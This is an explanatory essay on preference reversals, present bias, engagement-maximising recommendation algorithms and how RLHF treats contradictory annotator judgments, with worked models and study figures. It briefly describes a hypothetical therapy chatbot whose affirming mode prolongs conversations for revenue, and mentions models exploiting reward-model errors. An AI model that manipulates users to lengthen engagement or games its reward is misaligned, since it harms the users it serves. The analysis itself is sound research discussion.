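Errors can produce a lopsided pattern if most people prefer the safe bet and also find pricing harder than choosing. Suppose 70% prefer the safe bet, and students make errors in 10% of choices and 40% of prices. Then 27% of the results would be contradictions in the common direction and 15% in the other. The actual figures in the first experiment were 42.5% and 3.1%. No combination of preferences and error rates fits that experiment's whole table, because it would require p(1 − p) = 0.295, where p is the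 share of people who prefer the safe bet, and p(1 − p) cannot exceed 0.25. The other two experiments also gave impossible values.

One student's answers show the difference between noise and a reversal. According to an interview transcript that Lichtenstein and Slovic released, he chose a safe bet over a long shot all three times he was offered the choice. He priced the safe bet at 400 points each time, and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. His prices for the long shot varied, as a random utility model would predict, but even the lowest was 100 points above his price for the bet he always chose.

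Errors that tend to go in one direction are harder to rule out. Loomes and Pogrebna describe MacCrimmon and Smith's suggestion that people who are unsure what a bet is worth have more room to overstate the value of a long shot. A price of $7 is plausible for a bet that might pay $16, but absurd for one that pays $4 at most. This explanation still relies on imprecision, but averaging more prices wouldn't remove the resulting bias.

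### Overpriced long shots

Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people naming a price start from the prize and adjust it downwards, usually by too little. A choice between two bets has no such starting point, so people pay more attention to the chances of winning and to what they could lose. A second experiment with 49 pairs of bets supported this. Students chose the safe bet more often when the long shot carried the larger loss, but the losses had no such effect on prices. A larger prize for the long shot raised its price relative to the safe bet's and had almost no effect on choices.

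Another possibility is that people's preferences go round in a circle. Suppose someone prefers the safe bet to the long shot, the long shot to $3.80 in cash, and $3.80 to the safe bet. Her prices would then report her preferences accurately, with the long shot above $3.80 and the safe bet below it. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, separated these explanations by also having people choose between each bet and a sure sum that lay between their two prices. For someone who chose the safe bet but priced it lower, there are four possible results:

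| Long shot or $3.80? | Safe bet or $3.80? | What explains the reversal |
|---|---|---|
| $3.80 | $3.80 | She overpriced the long shot |
| Long shot | Safe bet | She underpriced the safe bet |
| $3.80 | Safe bet | She did both |
| Long shot | $3.80 | Her choices are circular |

Tversky and colleagues concluded that preference reversals happened mainly because people overpriced long shots. Loomes and Pogrebna put the share of reversals due to circular choices in that study at perhaps 5% to 10%. They question the method because participants' pay depended only on which bet they priced higher, so participants had no reason to state exact values. The study also used only a few preset sums, which could miss circular choices that would appear with other sums.

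Loomes and Pogrebna therefore inferred what each bet was worth to a person from repeated choices between the bet and various guaranteed sums. Most of the reversals disappeared when they used these inferred values, but returned strongly when the same people stated their prices directly. This suggests that most people's choices reveal a fairly consistent ranking of these bets, which their stated prices distort.

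A method that recovers a stable ranking of bets may not recover one for other options, such as payments that arrive at different times. *Diagnosing the causes of intertemporal preference reversals* also allows for variable answers, but finds substantial circularity in people's choices between such payments, as well as overpricing.

### One at a time or side by side

A student in the roulette experiment said his view of a long shot changed when he priced it "because it wasn't being compared with something". The psychologist Christopher Hsee showed in 1996 that seeing options separately instead of together can reverse a preference, even if people state prices in both cases. His study used two second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Among people who saw only one dictionary, those shown the one in good condition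 offered more. People who saw both offered more for the one with 20,000 entries.

Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, so the number hardly affects how they judge a dictionary they see alone. A torn cover looks bad even without a comparison. When people see the dictionaries side by side, the difference in entries becomes obvious and they give it more weight.

Annotators usually compare replies side by side, like the people who saw both dictionaries. According to Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers commonly train on comparisons and use ratings as supplementary information. But users normally see a single reply. An annotator who compares two explanations of a medicine's side effects may notice that one leaves out a serious risk, whereas a user who saw only that explanation might be satisfied with it. The comparison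 is the better guide here, but it is a worse guide if it makes the annotator choose based on a slight difference in tone that no user would notice or care about.

Scores can also depend on what else is presented. *SAM Audio* (2025), which introduces a model for picking out sounds in recordings, reports that people gave an output a lower score when they heard it alongside a better one. An output that gets a 4 in such a test might get a different score from someone who heard it alone.

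### When ratings and comparisons of AI replies disagree

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested the two methods on replies from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Annotators scored single replies from 1 to 7, considering accuracy, coherence and harmlessness as well as their own impression. Separately, annotators saw pairs of the same replies and either picked one or called them equal. The researchers then converted the scores into comparisons, so a 5 for reply A and a 4 for reply B counted as a preference for A, and equal scores counted as a tie.

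The converted ratings matched the direct comparisons for 40.6% of 500 pairs when people were the judges. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, they matched for 42% of about 42,000 pairs. The two methods therefore disagreed about 60% of the time. The human results break down like this:

| Ratings and direct comparisons | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same winner | 27.3% |
| A tie by both methods | 13.3% |
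| A tie by one method, a winner by the other | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

Most of the disagreements involve a tie. An annotator who rates replies A and B 5 each and then picks A in a direct comparison may have slightly preferred A all along, but by too little for a seven-point scale to record. The two methods produced opposite winners for only 14.2% of pairs, or about a third of the pairs for which both produced a winner.

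Even that third is close to what happens when the method stays the same. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which studies how assistants should use what they remember about people, had ten participants repeat their comparisons of replies after three days. They favoured the same reply 73.9% of the time if they had first called it much better, and 58.6% if slightly better.

Bansal and colleagues also checked how well one annotator's comparisons matched the majority view of three others. They gave half a point when only one side called a tie, and agreement came to 62.7%. Scoring the ratings against the comparisons in the same way gives 40.6 + 45.0/2, or 63.1%. Switching between ratings and comparisons seems to have made about as much difference as switching annotators, so the 60% figure is weak evidence of a reversal like the one with the bets.

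Bansal and colleagues found mixed reasons for the conflicts between ratings and comparisons. Pairs with conflicting results were closer in quality, and annotators disagreed more with one another about them, as we would expect from random error. But the researchers also concluded from annotators' explanations that people focus on different qualities in the two tasks. They write in their abstract that people give higher ratings to denser replies but prefer accuracy in comparisons. In an example they discuss, however, annotators who compared the replies favoured the denser one, while raters marked it down for being dense. Unlike the reversals with bets, the differences described in these explanations have no consistent direction.

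The choice of method did affect which model came out ahead. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons. For each of 553 new instructions, each reward model picked the best of 64 replies from Alpaca-7B. People then judged these replies, and ordinary Alpaca replies, against those of an older OpenAI model. The table shows how much each reward model raised Alpaca's win rate, in percentage points:

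| Reward model trained on | When people compared replies | When people rated replies |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| Comparisons | 11.2 | 4.3 |

Training on comparisons looked about twice as effective when people compared replies, and slightly less effective when they rated them. The 0.7-point gap under ratings is about four instructions out of 553, so it is safer to say that the advantage disappeared than that it reversed. Still, a developer who tested only with comparisons would have been confident about a lead that didn't appear in the ratings.

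Later experiments with AI judges found a more systematic difference between the methods. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took replies that a language model had judged the worse of two and rewrote them to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The rewriting flipped about 35% of the model's preferences when it compared replies, but only 9% when it scored them separately. In another test, the two replies followed the formatting instructions equally well and differed only in style. The four models gave both replies the same score in 85% to 93% of cases, but called a tie in only 2% to 7% of comparisons. Asking the models for a winner seems to have made them favor one reply for its style.

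Comparisons have an advantage over ratings with human judges, because a generous scorer and a harsh one can still prefer the same item. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), annotators judging aesthetic quality agreed with one another more when they compared items than when they scored them. They used the rating scale very differently, with some giving the lowest or highest score only 10% of the time and others as much as 81%.

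*Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) combines thumbs-up ratings with comparisons by assuming that each item has a single value that generates both. This works if the two methods differ only in noise. If comparing makes people favour assertive replies, the combined estimate will blend two preferences, in proportions that depend on how many answers of each type the developer collected.

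Even comparisons alone may not fit a single set of scores. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, found that votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare replies from two AI models, contain more circular results than sampling noise would produce. But pooled votes can be circular even when each voter's ranking is consistent. If one person ranks three models A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Xing attributes the circular results to limited attention, since people examine some pairs more carefully than others.

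### Do people construct their preferences or discover them?

Paul Slovic, who ran the original experiments with Sarah Lichtenstein, came to believe that people often construct a preference while they answer. On this view, the student with the 400-point safe bet had no value for it in mind until someone asked him for a price, and the request for a price made the prize seem important. Charles Plott, who had tried to make the reversals disappear, argued in the 1990s that people do have stable preferences but need practice, feedback and a reason to care before they discover them. On Plott's view, early answers are a poor guide to those preferences.

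Plott's view predicts that choices and prices will come to agree as people gain experience. If Slovic is right, practice may make each type of answer steadier without bringing the two together.

Interviews after the roulette experiment fit either view. Lichtenstein and Slovic tried to talk eleven students out of their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so only after hearing how someone could exploit them. A student who prefers the safe bet but values it at 400 points and the long shot at 550 should be willing to buy the long shot for 550, swap it for the safe bet, and sell that for 400. He would lose 150 points and could then repeat the same trades. The other two students refused to change anything. Plott could say that the nine who changed their answers had discovered a mistake, and Slovic could say that they had constructed a new answer under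 pressure from the experimenter.

The evidence on incentives has shifted somewhat in Plott's favour since 1979. Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz (2010), in *Preference Reversals*, re-examined existing experiments and found that payments that reward truthful answers brought choices and prices closer together. With such payments, a model of stable preferences plus error fitted the data as well as any model could. That fit does not settle the matter, because a model with separate error rates for choosing and pricing, like the one above, has three unknowns and only three independent frequencies to match. It fits perfectly whenever the values that solve its equations all lie between 0 and 1.

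Experience seems to help even without money. Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz (2012), in *The "play-out" effect and preference reversals*, found that playing out the bets, unpaid, was enough to make the results consistent with stable preferences expressed with some error. They suggest that people use the outcomes to keep score. Players may be learning how much they like each bet, as Plott would expect, or the game may be giving them a goal they didn't have before.

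Markets give people repeated practice and feedback. Grether and Cox (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, tested the effects of both, along with incentives, in market and non-market settings. Collins and James (2015) credit these factors with reducing the number of reversals. In some experiments with repetition and feedback, the remaining reversals are about equally common in both directions, as they would be if only random error remained. This is the best evidence for Plott's view, although people who see market prices may also adjust their own prices towards them.

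Most annotation offers nothing like this. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies Slovic's view to the ratings that developers collect. In one dataset, people had rated the harmfulness of requests from 0 to 100, including pairs that the researchers considered equivalent but differently worded. The same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a more technical version.

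That annotator may have constructed a different judgment from each wording, or may not have understood the technical version. The figure comes from only three pairs of requests, and in 70.8% of cases the ratings were within 15 points of each other. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one reply is clearly better. They expect people to construct preferences mainly on unfamiliar or value-laden questions, such as whether an AI's neutral answer about a controversial celebrity is balanced or evasive. One annotator rated the same answer of that kind 87 on one occasion and 54 on another.

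A person can gain some of the experience Plott had in mind by using an assistant. The writer who asks for blunt criticism has received it for months, used it to cut paragraphs and seen what happened to her chapters. An annotator who compares two critiques of a stranger's chapter has never revised a draft with either. If both say they prefer blunt criticism, the writer's answer is better evidence of a stable preference.

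## When a person wants one thing now and another later, which counts?

A woman learning Spanish tells her assistant on Sunday that she wants a grammar lesson on Monday evening. When Monday evening comes, she asks for funny videos. The assistant offered the same two options in the same way both times. Unlike the reversals with bets and prices, this one comes from a change in how soon she will get what she picks. If it happens most weeks, her Sunday and Monday answers are both steady tendencies, and more data will only strengthen the evidence for each.

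### The beta-delta model

Economists usually explain this pattern by present bias, or extra weight on immediate rewards. The standard model has two parameters, β and δ. If u₀ is the benefit a person gets today, u₁ the benefit she gets tomorrow, and so on, the whole sequence is worth this much to her today:

u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

Here δ is the ordinary discount factor, which shrinks a benefit by the same proportion for every extra day of waiting. β shrinks every benefit that doesn't arrive today by the same factor, whether it is one day away or a hundred. Someone with a β of 1 has no present bias.

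Suppose the learner's β is 0.6 and she doesn't discount the future in any other way, so δ is 1. An amusing video is worth 6 to her on the evening she watches it. A lesson is worth 9, but the benefit comes a day later, when she can follow more of a conversation.

| When she chooses | Monday's video | Monday's lesson |
|---|---|---|
| On Monday evening | 6 | 0.6 × 9 = 5.4 |
| On Sunday | 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 | 0.6 × 9 = 5.4 |

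On Sunday both benefits are in the future, so β reduces both and she prefers the lesson. On Monday β reduces only the lesson's benefit, so she prefers the video. She will switch this way whenever the video is worth between 5.4 and 9. Ordinary discounting can't produce the switch. With a δ of 0.9 and no present bias, she would prefer the lesson by 8.1 to 6 on Monday and by 7.29 to 5.4 on Sunday.

People also differ in whether they expect their preferences to switch. In a lecture on present bias, Laibson (2018) contrasts a sophisticated smoker, who wishes she would quit next week but knows she won't, with a naive one, who is sure she will despite having failed for years. A sophisticated learner might ask her assistant on Sunday to hold back the videos, while a naive one would see no need to.

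*Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (2026) shows that random changes in how much a person discounts the future can produce the same reversals as present bias.

### Snacks, films and phones

Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, offered free snacks to 200 employees of firms in Amsterdam. Each person chose from apples, bananas, chocolate bars, crisps and nuts, to be delivered in a week. When the researchers came back, they brought all the snacks, pretended to have no record of the first choice, and asked what the person wanted now. They had told each person in advance whether this visit would be just after lunch or late in the afternoon, when most people would be hungry.

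| State when planning | State when eating | Planned to have fruit | Of those, switched to an unhealthy snack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 22% | 82% |
| Just had lunch | Hungry | 44% | 82% |
| Hungry | Just had lunch | 56% | 69% |
| Just had lunch | Just had lunch | 74% | 62% |

About 70 of the 99 people who had planned to eat fruit switched to something unhealthy, while about five of the other 101 switched to fruit. The overall share choosing fruit fell from roughly a half to a sixth, whereas random error around fixed preferences would have left it about the same in both weeks. The true gap may be wider, because many people felt they ought to take what they had first picked, and the researchers had to tell them they were free to change.

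Film choices show a similar pattern. In *Mixing virtue and vice*, Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman (1999) had people choose between highbrow and lowbrow films. According to Laibson (2010), in *Empirical evidence on quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, 66% chose a lowbrow film, such as *Four Weddings and a Funeral*, to watch that night, but only 37% chose one for the following Wednesday and 29% for the Wednesday after that. Some of the highbrow picks for later dates may reflect a taste for variety, since people who choose several films at once also like to mix them, as Read and colleagues predicted and found. The snack study avoids this problem because each person picked one snack at a time.

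*A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025) combined 86 studies to estimate the strength of present bias, measured by β, where 1 means no bias. For money, the average β is 0.938, which is close to no bias, perhaps because people who receive $10 today don't have to spend it today. For other rewards, the average is 0.750 (95% confidence interval 0.643 to 0.857), and the bias is stronger for things people consume than for work they have to do.

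The learner's β of 0.6 is therefore lower than average. With a β of 0.75, the lesson would be worth 6.75 to her on Monday, more than the video. An assistant shouldn't assume that people will always abandon their plans for a tempting option.

An assistant also can't measure a person's present bias (β) once and use that figure everywhere. In an experiment with 697 Chinese high school students, Cheung, Tymula and Wang found strong present bias for both money and food, but a student's bias for one was only moderately correlated with their bias for the other. In *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets*, Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2021) also found that estimates differ substantially from study to study.

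Some people want protection from their own later choices. For *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) recruited about 2,000 American adults and installed an app on their phones that recorded their use of social media, YouTube and web browsers. A randomly chosen group could set daily time limits for each app. A new limit took effect the next day and usually couldn't be overridden on the spot, so setting one meant planning ahead.

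In the group, 78% chose to set limits tight enough to bind and kept them to the end of the experiment. Their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the limits for three more weeks. They were only slightly naive about their future use, which people without limits underestimated by about 4%.

The researchers also paid a random group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use. Use fell by 56 minutes a day during the three weeks of payments. It was still 12 minutes a day lower three to six weeks after the payments ended, because using less had become a habit. Allcott and colleagues put both findings into a model and estimate that self-control problems, together with the habits they strengthen, account for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day.

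Volunteers for such a study may be unusually keen to cut down, and the surveys guided them through setting limits that matched their own ideal. People who found the feature in a menu would probably use it less. Participants also varied widely around the averages. In a later summary of the experiment, also titled *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), the effect of self-control problems is under 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% of participants had no wish to change how much they used their phones. An assistant that nudged everyone to use their phone less would be wrong about many of them.

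### When more engagement means less benefit

Kleinberg and colleagues work out what happens when a platform learns from people in this position. In their model of an impulsive self and a forward-looking, or long-run, self, a session goes like this:

1. The long-run self opens the app. After each item it still wants more with probability q, so on average it wants 1/(1 − q) items.
2. Each item it wants is worth v on average. Watching takes time that the user could have spent on something else worth W, so the net benefit is v − W.
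3. Once the long-run self has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it. But each item appeals to the impulsive self with probability p, and whenever that happens she stays for another. The average overrun is p/(1 − p) items, and each one costs her W.
4. The long-run self knows all this beforehand. If the overrun would cost more than the rest of the session is worth, it doesn't open the app at all.

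Adding up the two parts of the session gives

Benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The value p measures what Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness, the pull of just one more. It raises session length and lowers benefit. Suppose the learner gets 3 from each video she wants, her time is otherwise worth 1, and q is 0.75, so that she wants four videos on average:

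| Moreishness (p) | Unwanted videos | Session length | Benefit to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 0.89 (8/9) | 8 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9, if she came | 0 | 0 |

As the videos become harder to stop watching, the platform sees her sessions triple in length, with no sign of a problem until she quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if only this moreishness varies, the level that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with no net benefit.

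Session length alone can't reveal the problem. If the platform instead improved its videos so that she wanted five of them, with no moreishness, her session would also grow from four videos to five, but her benefit would rise from 8 to 10. In the table, the same increase in length lowers her benefit to 7.

Removing all the pull can leave a user worse off, because what appeals to the impulsive self is often more enjoyable for the long-run self too. Suppose each video is worth 3 + p instead of 3. Then her benefit is 8 with no moreishness, 9 when p is 0.5, and 7.2 when p is 0.8, so longer sessions make her happier only up to a point.

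Engagement can also be a poor guide to benefit when nobody is being impulsive. An assistant could explain a grammar rule in four messages worth 3 each, for a total benefit of 4 × (3 − 1) = 8, or in ten messages worth 1.5 each, for a total of 10 × (1.5 − 1) = 5. The learner stays for all ten because the explanation isn't complete until the last one. In the model, if the most engaging material isn't also the most beneficial, it must either be more moreish or hold people's interest for longer with less valuable items.

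The prediction that people quit assumes they foresee the overrun. If the learner expects only seven unwanted videos when p is 0.9, she will keep opening the app, even though it leaves her worse off each time. The phone users' 4% error suggests that most people don't misjudge by that much on average, but a small error is enough to keep someone who is close to quitting. The model also leaves out habit, which was important in the payments experiment.

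### Holding back to steer the algorithm

The user in that model takes whatever the platform offers. Shirali (2025) asks whether the user could train the algorithm instead, in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*. In this version, the user's long-run self decides whether to start each item, and her impulsive self decides how long to stay. The algorithm is designed to maximise engagement, and it infers what kind of user she is from what she accepts and refuses.

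Suppose the algorithm can offer the learner either comic clips, worth 8 to her, or lessons, worth 10. The clips hold her attention twice as long. If she accepts whatever it offers, the algorithm has no reason to offer lessons. She can change that by refusing the clips, but then she gets nothing that round.

Whether refusing pays depends on how far ahead she looks. Let γ be the weight she puts on the next round relative to this one. If she accepts clips indefinitely, she gets 8 + 8γ + 8γ² + …, which comes to 8/(1 − γ). If she refuses once and gets lessons from then on, the total is 10γ/(1 − γ). Refusing is better only if γ is above 0.8. Shirali expresses this as a planning horizon of 1/(1 − γ), so she has to look more than five rounds ahead. In general the critical horizon is

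value of the better item / (value of the better item − value of the tempting item)

If clips were worth 9, it would be ten rounds. If her horizon is shorter than that, the algorithm ends up steering her. This calculation applies when most other users are happy with clips, so the algorithm offers them by default and she has to prove she is different.

A signal that takes a little effort helps. Suppose she has a button to say she isn't interested, and pressing it takes 1 unit of effort. She can press it and still watch about half the clips, so she gets 8/2 − 1 = 3 while signaling her preference, instead of nothing. The critical horizon falls from 5 rounds to 3.5.

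Shirali applies the model to a chatbot that charges by use and has several modes. A student benefits from long conversations, which also bring in more revenue. An engineer who needs a quick answer is in the learner's position. So is someone in therapy with a chatbot whose affirming mode uses emotional validation to prolong conversations, even if that delays progress. The client decides whether to talk to the chatbot, the client's impulsive self decides for how long, and the algorithm selects the starting mode each week.

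These cases are illustrations and use no data from real chatbots. Unlike a viewer of clips, a chatbot user can also say what she wants in a sentence. But in the model, a signal works only if she also engages less with what she doesn't want. An algorithm rewarded for long conversations gains nothing by giving short answers to an engineer who asks for them but still reads the long ones. Shirali's mathematics would also apply to a system that maximises approval instead of time. The mathematics assumes that users know what each option is worth to them and that the algorithm has access to their strategies, and both are generous assumptions.

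### Is the long-run self the real one?

Both models measure benefit by the long-run self's preferences, although Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that one might instead say a person has two inconsistent sets of preferences. Under some welfare criteria, one option is better than another only if both selves prefer it, so neither the learner's lesson nor the video would rank above the other.

The beta-delta model provides a decent argument for favoring the long-run self. On Sunday, β discounts the lesson and the video equally, so she prefers the one with the larger benefit. She would make the same choice on Saturday or a month earlier, and she disagrees only on Monday evening. The phone users gave up money to have their plans enforced, which suggests that they also favored their long-run preferences.

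But the argument assumes that on Sunday she knows what the video will be worth to her on Monday. Suppose she expects 6, but she comes home on Monday after a dreadful day at work and a laugh is worth 10. She then prefers the video to the lesson, 10 to 9, without any present bias, because on Sunday she underestimated what the video would be worth. An assistant that had only her two requests would see the same switch in both cases.

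Read and van Leeuwen found that people can misjudge what they will want later. Among people choosing a snack for a time when they knew they would be hungry, 44% of those who chose just after lunch picked fruit, compared with 22% of those who were already hungry. The first group seems to have underestimated how much hunger would affect what they wanted. Hungry people also chose more junk food for a time when they would have just eaten. Planning is therefore a momentary choice too, affected by how someone feels at the time.

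Hunger doesn't explain everything, because even among people who were hungry both times, nine of the eleven who had planned to eat fruit changed their minds. They could have predicted what they would want from what they already wanted when they planned. Read and van Leeuwen compare them to smokers who promise to quit after a last cigarette, and suggest that people demand self-control of their future selves that they won't demand of themselves now. This could be weakness on the day, or it could be that people readily commit their future selves to effort they don't have to make yet. For example, when the learner books five lessons for next week from her sofa, she doesn't have to do any work until Monday.

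The long-run self can also be too strict. In *Remedying Hyperopia*, Keinan and Kivetz (2008) use "hyperopia", or long-sightedness, to describe people denying themselves too much and regretting it later. Suppose the learner plans a lesson for every evening of the year, keeps to the plan, and ends up wishing she had spent some of those evenings laughing. Her plans and choices agree throughout, so under either model she has made no mistake. An assistant that helped her resist videos would make things worse.

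Even the harm from watching too long depends on taking the long-run self's side. In the model, every video after the fourth is worth nothing because the long-run self has had enough. If those videos were worth 0.8 each to her, against 1 for the alternative, each would leave her only 0.2 worse off. With p at 0.8, her benefit would be 7.2 instead of 4, and the longer session would have done little harm.

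The phone experiment also suggests that losses from overuse can be modest by the planner's own standard. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cost American social media users about $20 billion a year in total, while estimates of the value users get from a single platform run from $50 billion to over $300 billion. Paying people to cut down improved their concentration but had no significant effect on their happiness or life satisfaction, though the experiment measured at most six weeks of reduced use.

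Read and colleagues ended their film study without settling which way of choosing comes closer to what people "really" want. An assistant could ask the learner on Tuesday, when she knows how tired she was on Monday and the videos are no longer in front of her. Even then, she may underrate that tiredness, because people partly reconstruct what they used to want from what they want now.

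## What does RLHF do with an annotator who contradicts themselves?

An assistant can ask the Spanish learner again on Tuesday, but RLHF developers seldom do this with annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that in the most widely used preference datasets, the same person rarely judges the same output twice. If an annotator would have answered differently the next day, the dataset usually doesn't show it.

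### From one click to a trained model

Suppose a tenant asks an assistant to explain a clause in her lease, and the developer wants to know which of two replies is better, a detailed one (A) or a short one (B). The judgment goes through five steps:

1. An annotator picks A or B. She often has to choose even if she has no preference.
2. The developer records her choice as a label. She usually sees the pair only once, though other people may label it too. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts from a pool of 16 labelled each of 5,651 pairs of research reports.
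3. The developer pools the labels without names, or reduces the labels for each pair to a majority vote.
4. A reward model learns the scores that make these labels most probable under the Bradley–Terry formula.
5. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring replies more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model that training started with.

Suppose ten labels come in, seven for A and three for B. Let d be the score gap between A and B, and let σ(d) be the Bradley–Terry probability that someone picks A. In the fourth step, training looks for the d that minimises this loss:

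−7 ln σ(d) − 3 ln(1 − σ(d))

The minimum is at σ(d) = 0.7, which makes the score gap ln(7/3), or 0.85.

Suppose another annotator labels the pair twice and contradicts herself, picking A in the morning and B in the afternoon. Her labels add −ln σ(d) − ln(1 − σ(d)) to the loss, a term that is smallest when the score gap d is zero. The count becomes eight to four, and d falls to ln 2, or 0.69. Standard training treats her labels as evidence that the two replies are about equally good, rather than discarding or flagging them. That is correct if she has no preference, but not if she misread a reply, or wanted detail in the morning and brevity in the afternoon.

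A majority vote makes a preference look stronger than it is. If each of three annotators picks A with probability 0.7, A wins the vote 78% of the time. With five annotators, it wins 84% of the time. A reward model trained only on the winners would learn a reward gap of 1.29 with three annotators or 1.64 with five, instead of 0.85.

### Seven against three

Very different groups of annotators can produce the same 70:30 split. The table shows three of them, assuming that the developer draws annotators at random from a large group with these proportions:

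| Annotators | Labels for A | Two annotators agree | One annotator gives the same answer twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven in ten always pick A, three always pick B | 70% | 58% | 100% |
| Everyone picks A 70% of the time | 70% | 58% | 58% |
| Four in ten always pick A, six have no preference and pick at random | 70% | 58% | 70% |

The right response differs for each group. If three people in ten always want the short reply, the assistant should learn who they are and give it to them. If everyone wavers, A is the best guess for everyone unless the developer knows more about the occasion. If six in ten don't care, A pleases the other four and leaves nobody worse off.

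One group of annotators might contain 70% who always pick A and 30% who always pick B, while in another group everyone picks A 70% of the time. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that a developer can't use anonymous forced choices to tell these groups apart, however many labels it collects. Asking the same people again can separate lasting disagreement from wavering. To measure lasting disagreement, they take each annotator's probability of picking A minus her probability of picking B, and calculate the variance of this difference across annotators. In the first group the difference is 1 for people who always pick A and −1 for people who always pick B, so the variance is 0.84. In the second group it is 0.4 for everyone, so the variance is zero.

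Half of this variance always equals the rate at which two different annotators disagree minus the rate at which a single annotator, asked twice, gives different answers. In the first group these rates are 42% and 0%, and in the second they are both 42%. Asking annotators to label the same pair again can be enough to choose between these two explanations, even with only a few repeats. If ten annotators each label the pair twice and each repeats their own first answer, the group is unlikely to be one in which everyone wavers, because such a group would produce this result only 0.4% of the time.

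Repeating a question can't identify annotators who have no preference, because someone who picks at random gives the same pattern of answers as someone who really prefers A half the time and B the other half. An "about the same" button can identify them. Saravanan and colleagues show that a developer needs both the button and the repeated questions to recover annotators' preferences fully. They tested this only on synthetic data, and they assume that an annotator's first answer doesn't affect her second.

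### How training turns 70% into 99.98%

The fifth step can make a modest preference overwhelming. Suppose the starting model gives A and B equally often, and let p be how often the trained model gives A. Training chooses the p that maximises

pd − β[p ln(2p) + (1 − p) ln(2(1 − p))]

The first term rewards the model for giving the higher-scoring reply. The bracket measures how far the model has drifted from 50:50, and β sets how heavily drift counts against it. At the maximum, ln(p / (1 − p)) = d/β. Since d is ln(7/3), the odds of A are (7/3)^(1/β).

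| β | How often the model gives A if 70% of labels favour it | How often if 55% favour it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 98.6% | 73% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 88% |

The same rule applies when a trained assistant chooses among a huge number of possible replies. According to the statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the ideal trained model multiplies each reply's original probability by e^(score/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. Developers use the penalty partly to stop the model from exploiting mistakes in the reward model. They don't choose β based on how strongly annotators felt about the replies.

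Giving the detailed reply almost every time is reasonable if every tenant wavers at random, because it is still the best guess. But if three tenants in ten always want the short reply, a β of 0.1 means they almost never get it. The last column is more worrying, because a 55:45 lean could come from something as trivial as the wording of the instructions, and training can turn it into a reply the assistant gives 88% of the time.

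### Scoring the same greeting 10, 50 and 100

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions in two datasets in which people score items on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, about 1,500 people in 75 countries rated replies from many language models. PluriHarms is the collection of harm ratings that includes the two nuclear reactor requests. They found pairs of very similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs were inconsistent (19.9%), as were 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

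Both figures include differences that may be sensible. Of the 136 PRISM pairs, only 65 had identical prompts and replies, so in the others the person may have liked one reply better. In a wider count of PRISM in the paper's appendix, the rate is about 55% whether the prompts are loosely similar or identical. If changes of mind caused most of these gaps, the rate should depend more on prompt similarity, so differences between the replies are a likelier explanation.

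The PluriHarms figure comes from just seven pairs of prompts, each rated by up to 100 people. In four of the pairs, the researchers thought one request was more harmful than the other. For example, one prompt asks how a school records grades, while the other asks what personal details it keeps about its pupils. In about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases, the ratings differed in the direction the researchers expected. By their stricter classification, 11.6% of the 673 cases were strongly inconsistent.

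They then examined the 44 PRISM cases in which one person had given different scores to exactly the same reply from the same model. They sorted these into four types:

| Type | Example | Cases | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | A friendly reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | A request for a short story got cookbook advice, scored 100 and 50 | 14 | Ask in a better way and interpret with caution |
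| Measurement artefact | A reply that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 | 1 | Use for training |

The term "non-attitude" comes from research on opinion surveys. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that, on some issues, many people's answers changed almost randomly over a period of months. People without an opinion may still give an answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

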